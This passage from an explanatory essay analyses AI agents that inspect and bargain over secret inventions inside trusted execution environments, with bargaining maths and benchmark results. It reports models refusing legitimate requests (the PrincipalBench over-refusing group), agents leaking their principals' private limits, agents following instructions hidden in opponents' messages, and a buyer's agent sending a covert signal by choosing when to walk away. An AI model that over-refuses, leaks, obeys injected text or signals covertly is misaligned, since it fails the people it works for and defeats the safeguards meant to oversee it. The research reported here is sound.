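Choosing models from different companies helps only somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Mixing strong and weak models helped more in Hossain and colleagues' tests, where the correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight one was 0.07. But more independence didn't always mean better verdicts. On the 400 pairs, the three frontier models reached 93.3% by majority vote, while the mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5%. On a second dataset,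 the mixed panel scored higher, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

A panel may not even beat its best member. Kohli had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes hardly helped. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found no clear gain from juries on any of seven test sets. However, the panel in *SynthAVE* beat each of its judges.

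These studies cover ordinary mistakes. Deliberate slants may be less correlated, since a seller would have to influence several suppliers. The parties also can't know in advance which inspector is best, so a panel of three or five is still a reasonable precaution against a bad choice. The plan should release only the majority's answer, because publishing the vote count of a panel of five would raise the most the verdict can reveal from 1 bit to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

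Beyond that, another model adds little. In Kohli's data, going from five judges to nine raised the equivalent number from 1.96 to 2.18. For factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) instead adds a separate check against evidence when a panel accepts a claim but its judges are likely to share a blind spot. For a furnace method, that check could be a trial run at an independent laboratory under an NDA. This again exposes the secret to a human expert who can't forget it, so the parties might save it for cases where the inspectors accept the claim and most of the value depends on one doubtful test.

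## Giving each side its own agent instead

Every member of a panel of inspectors still owes duties to both sides. The alternative is to give each side its own agent, which in principle owes duties only to that side. The buyer's agent and the seller's agent meet inside one TEE, examine the secret and bargain over the price. If they don't agree, the TEE deletes everything.

### Four million alone, ten million together

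In Stephenson and colleagues' economic model of this design, an invention has a value ω, which the seller knows and the buyer doesn't. Without a deal, the seller can still earn a share α of that value by developing the invention alone. If α is 0.4 for the method worth 10 million, the seller could make 4 million from it without the buyer.

Without a TEE, the buyer can use any part of the method it sees without paying, since the model has no patents or NDAs. The seller foresees this and reveals nothing. It earns 4 million alone, the buyer earns nothing, and the other 6 million is lost. Economists call this a hold-up problem, because the seller would be at the buyer's mercy after a disclosure it can't undo.

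With a TEE, events run in this order:

1. The seller learns what the invention is worth.
2. Each side decides whether to send an agent. If either refuses, there is no disclosure and no sale.
3. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the method.
4. Inside the TEE, the seller's agent shows the method to the buyer's agent. They bargain, and each then accepts or exits.
5. If both accept, the TEE releases the method and the payment together. If either exits, or an agreed time runs out, the TEE deletes the session.

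For the bargaining, the model uses a standard solution named after the mathematician John Nash. The agents choose the payoffs u_S and u_B that maximise

(u_S − αω) × u_B, where u_S + u_B = ω

Each bracket is what one side gains over having no deal, and the product is largest when the gains are equal. The seller therefore receives its fallback plus half of the rest:

αω + ½(ω − αω) = ω(1 + α)/2

For the 10-million method, the price is 4 million plus half of 6 million, or 7 million. The table applies the same rule to all three possible methods, in millions.

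| Value to the buyer | Probability | Seller's fallback | Price | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The buyer gains 1.2 million on average and the seller receives 2.8 million. With an accurate inspector and a fixed price of 4 million, the buyer gained 1.8 million and the seller received 1.2 million. Bargaining allows the 2-million method to be sold, but the buyer is worse off because it pays more for the good one. But a seller who could make 4 million alone has no reason to sell for that, so a buyer facing this seller couldn't count on the old price anyway.

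The buyer might try to win some of this back by giving its agent only 5 million. The seller's agent may then settle for 5 million, which is still better than 4 million. Stephenson and colleagues discuss this tactic and how the seller can respond, either by revealing only part of the method or by insisting on checking the budget first. The buyer also loses any sale in which the seller's fallback is above 5 million.

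### What happens when the agents make mistakes

Real agents will misjudge prices, so Stephenson and colleagues give the buyer's agent a random error, spread evenly between −E and +E, on a scale where the best possible invention is worth 1. Two safeguards limit the damage. A budget cap stops the buyer's agent from paying more than the correct price for the best possible invention. An acceptance threshold makes the seller's agent refuse any offer below the correct price for the seller's actual invention.

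When the seller's share is 0.6, which corresponds to α = 0.2, the buyer's average gain falls to zero at E = 0.4 without the cap and at E = 0.6 with it. If the best invention is worth 10 million, the agent can be off by 4 million without the cap, or 6 million with it, before the buyer would do as well not to take part. Without the cap, if values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the buyer's share averages 0.4 × ½ and the average overpayment is E/2, so the two cancel when E is 0.4.

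The buyer can tolerate less when the seller has a better fallback. For α = 0.4, as in the 7-million sale, the same calculation gives limits of 0.3 without the cap and about 0.36 with it. The cap helps less because it rises with the seller's share.

These limits also set a low bar, since they compare the TEE with no sale at all. Half of the errors are negative, and the seller's agent refuses every offer that falls short, so half of the sales fail however small the errors are. An offer of 6.99 million for the 10-million method would end the session, although the seller could make only 4 million alone. Allowing a counteroffer would prevent most of these failures. The paper considers having the buyer's agent add a small constant to every offer, and finds that for large errors this is worthwhile only if the seller's share is below one half. The share is never that low in this model, because (1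 + α)/2 is above one half whenever the seller has any fallback.

### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

Stephenson and colleagues don't treat TEEs as unbreakable. They propose splitting the secret among TEEs from different providers, so that any k of them can reconstruct it and fewer than k learn nothing. Conspirators would share the value ω, but would face a penalty C if someone detected them. With p as the chance of detecting a breach at one provider, the paper's condition for safety is

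(1 − pᵏ) · ω/k ≤ pᵏ · C

and its stated solution is

ω ≤ k · [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / (1 − p)ᵏ · C

The solution doesn't follow from the condition. The condition uses pᵏ, the chance of detecting all k breaches, while the solution uses 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance of detecting at least one. With the paper's figures of three conspirators, p = 0.005 and C = $7.5 billion, the condition as written protects a secret worth about $2,800, while the solution protects one worth about $340 million. The solution makes more sense, since one detected breach is enough to expose a conspiracy.

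In an appendix, Stephenson and colleagues assume that bigger conspiracies are easier to spot, and arrive at a figure of about $1 billion. They set the penalty by supposing that a provider caught once would lose its whole confidential-computing business, and they call their assumptions somewhat ad hoc. A method worth $10 million is far below either figure. However, the agents have to read the whole method to judge it, so the complete secret is in one TEE while they talk. Splitting their computation across providers would avoid this, but would probably be very slow for a language model.

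### "What's the lowest you'd take?"

The model assumes that each agent is loyal to its own side apart from random errors, and that those errors don't depend on how complicated the invention is. Stephenson and colleagues concede that agents may make larger errors when an invention is complicated. If an agent consistently overpays, they suggest telling it to offer less, but that works only if someone has already measured the bias. Two agents built on similar AI models may also make the same mistakes.

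*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces a test of agents' loyalty called PrincipalBench. In each of its 75 cases, an agent gets a briefing from its principal, then talks with another AI that may probe, flatter or pressure it. In one case, the agent is selling a used car for $15,000 and must not reveal that its principal would take $12,000. In another, a colleague asks for a bread recipe that the principal is happy to share, and the agent fails if it refuses.

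The 13 models fell into two groups, with one in between. Nine failed less than 20% of the time, mostly resisting pressure while still doing what their principal had asked. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B failed 54% to 75% of the time, almost always by refusing legitimate requests. Li and Shi then used 24 cases they had written after finishing all training, with these results for the models they could test:

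| Group | Leaked a withheld fact | Revealed a private limit | Refused or missed a legitimate request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 18% | 9% | 9% |
| Over-refusing | 1% | 0% | 82% |

A seller might be tempted by the 1%, but an agent that protects secrets by refusing to do business won't sell anything.

Li and Shi tried a prompt with seven rules, training small models to imitate a larger one, and reinforcement learning. None of these methods produced a model that rarely leaked and rarely refused. Li and Shi think the trade-off is structural. That may be too strong a conclusion from these methods and 36 core cases, especially as the tests predate the current flagship models.

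Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that dispute bills by phone, so his employer has a commercial interest in the subject. The three AI judges agreed perfectly on 60 transcripts, but Li and Shi had chosen transcripts with clear outcomes.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured how much a leak hurts a bargaining agent. In its test, 17 open-weight models bargained with a scripted opponent that exploits everything it learns. A simple rule-based agent that kept its limit secret won 70% of the available gain. When it added one sentence stating that limit, it won nothing. Likewise, if the seller of the 10-million method admitted that it could make only 4 million alone, the price could fall from 7 million to 4 million.

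The models stated their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of the negotiations, and 48% of the agreements they reached broke at least one duty to the principal. Liu ran these models with little or no reasoning before each answer, and notes that real AI opponents often fail to exploit what they learn, so the losses in practice may be smaller. Li and Shi's prompt reduced breaches in the one model Liu tried it on, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

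An agent can't bargain without knowing its own side's limits, so withholding them won't work. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends checking each outgoing message instead. Inside the TEE, the plan could go further and let the agents exchange only numbers when they discuss the price, so that the other side couldn't tell a stated limit from any other offer.

### An agent that can't tell where it is

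The seller's agent can also be too cautious about the method itself. It should reveal the method freely inside the TEE, because a buyer's agent that sees less will offer less. But a language model cannot directly detect what machine it is running on, so it has to judge from the text it receives.

In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how ten models handle this. Each model played a seller's agent and was asked for technical details about each of ten inventions. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed everything). Each model was tested five times on each invention with each of four versions of the instructions, for a total of 2,000 runs.

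| What the seller's agent was told | All ten models | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.303 | 0.587 | 0.184 | 0.629 |
| It is in a TEE | 0.445 | 0.894 | 0.237 | 0.750 |
| The same, and the attestation passes | 0.468 | 0.926 | 0.640 | 0.219 |
| The same, and the attestation fails | 0.091 | 0.437 | 0.091 | 0.009 |

A failed attestation made all ten models reveal less. A successful one made seven reveal more and three reveal less, so the average barely changed. GPT-4o revealed far less after attestation showed that its surroundings were secure, while GPT-5.2 still revealed over 40% of the details after attestation failed.

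None of this ran in a real TEE, and the attestation was a prepared reply. Bottazzi and Park point out that a real TEE would have hidden the answers they needed to score. The judge was Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the ten models.

Bottazzi and Park came to this question through an earlier experiment with Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. They had expected AI players to form stronger alliances when failed talks stayed secret, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones.

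A seller can avoid much of this problem by having ordinary code, rather than the model, check the model's surroundings. The code can verify the attestation before the seller loads anything, as it does for a shared inspector, and then hand the files directly to the buyer's agent, so the seller's agent would only have to bargain.

### What the buyer's agent can't tell the buyer

Once the buyer's agent has read the files, it too has two loyalties, because it works for the buyer but must keep the method from the buyer if there is no deal.

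A model trained for loyalty to one party may be especially bad at keeping the other party's secrets from it. Li and Shi found that their seven rules sometimes made an agent withhold things from its own principal, which PrincipalBench counts as a failure. To reduce this, they labelled each message with who would read it. When the reader was the principal, the label included a note that "private" material was private only from others. This cut such refusals from 9 in 12 cases to 3, but in a TEE the same note would encourage the buyer's agent to pass on the seller's method.

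The seller therefore has to rely on the output filter, which releases either a completed deal or nothing. The buyer's agent can still send one signal through this filter by choosing when to walk away.

Suppose the buyer privately tells its agent to exit if the method is worth 10 million and buy it otherwise. Under the pricing rule above, the 2-million method costs 1.4 million and the worthless one costs nothing, so the buyer loses nothing by buying either. The buyer can now infer from "no deal" that a 10-million method exists. At the odds assumed earlier, it can expect to gain 6.2 million by developing its own version, compared with 3 million by buying the method for 7 million. Its average gain rises from 1.2 million to 0.3 × 6.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.16 million, and the seller of the best method gets nothing from the buyer.

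A fixed price of 4 million would discourage this trick, as it does with a buyer-trained inspector limited to yes and no. With negotiated prices, buying bad methods as cover costs the buyer nothing. The seller could demand a fee whenever the buyer's agent walks away, but the fee would have to exceed 3.2 million to remove the temptation, and it would also apply when an honest agent walks away by mistake. The seller could instead insist on approving the buyer's instructions, but separate agents were supposed to make that unnecessary.

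The other collisions between an inspector's duties fare differently:

- **The buyer's highest price.** Separate agents remove this conflict, provided that each can keep its own side's limit to itself. The figures from PrincipalBench and Liu suggest that many can't yet do so reliably.
- **Reasons for a no.** These matter less, because the agents can lower the price during the session. The buyer still learns nothing about why a session failed.
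- **A defect that gives away the method.** The buyer's agent can argue for a discount without telling the buyer what is wrong. After a failed session, it can't warn the buyer about anything.
- **An idea the buyer already has.** The agents could settle on 1 million for the seller's test results, which is fairer to the seller than a bare no. If they can't agree, the buyer's agent knows that the buyer's own untested sketch works and must not say so.
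- **Danger and lawbreaking.** Nothing changes, because neither agent works for the people living near the factory.

### One inspector or two agents

| | One shared inspector | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | A short list of verdicts that both sides approved | "No deal", or a sale at a price that hints at the buyer's valuation |
| Bias | One slant can decide the verdict | Opposing slants that may not cancel out |
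| Cost | One model to run, but long talks over its instructions | At least two models to run, and fewer instructions to agree on |
| Verification | Both sides test the same model | Each side tests its own agent, and both check the surrounding program |
| Bargaining | None, unless the plan includes a pricing rule | Part of the session, with an advantage for the better negotiator |

Using separate agents reduces bias and leaves less to verify. The seller has no say in choosing the buyer's agent, so it can't pick a generous one. If the buyer keeps its model and prompts private, the seller also can't test its files on an exact copy beforehand. The buyer no longer has to persuade the seller that its agent judges well. The seller only needs to know that the agent can't send anything out, although the walking-away trick shows why the seller may still want to see the agent's instructions.

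Instructions hidden in the opponent's messages remain a danger. Models in Liu's tests followed them in 5% to 57% of cases. The budget cap limits how much such an attack can cost the buyer.

Information now leaks from the buyer to the seller. After a successful sale, the buyer owns the method, so the seller has nothing left to hide. But a seller who knows that it received 70% of the value can divide the 7-million price by 0.7 and work out that the method is worth 10 million to this buyer. With a shared inspector and a fixed price, the seller would have learned only that the method is worth more than 4 million to the buyer.

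This matters if the two expect to deal again. Schlegel and Sun describe a seller who meets the same customer on two days, without knowing what the customer would pay. If that amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a seller who remembers the first day charges 0.3, then doubles the price for a customer who bought. Customers expect this, so some don't buy on the first day, and the seller averages 0.45 over the two days. A seller who forgets can charge 0.5 each day and averages 0.5 over the two days. Erasing the bargaining can therefore help the seller too, but the seller would still know about any payment into its own account.

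The biggest drawback of separate agents may be that bargaining skill affects the price. *Project Deal* describes a week-long marketplace that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which Claude agents traded goods for 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100. Stronger models got better prices, and people with weaker agents didn't notice that they were losing out, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. A small seller facing a large manufacturer could lose out in the same way, with far more money at stake. The two could agree to use the same model, but each would then give up the freedom to pick its own.

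They could also combine the designs. A shared inspector would estimate the method's value, and code would set the price at the seller's fallback plus half of the difference between that value and the fallback. This produces the 7-million price without a contest between negotiators, and since neither side can privately tell the inspector when to walk away, the buyer loses its free signal. The seller could still exaggerate its fallback. Claiming 6 million instead of 4 million would raise the price to 8 million, so the inspector should also look for evidence of the fallback in the seller's files.
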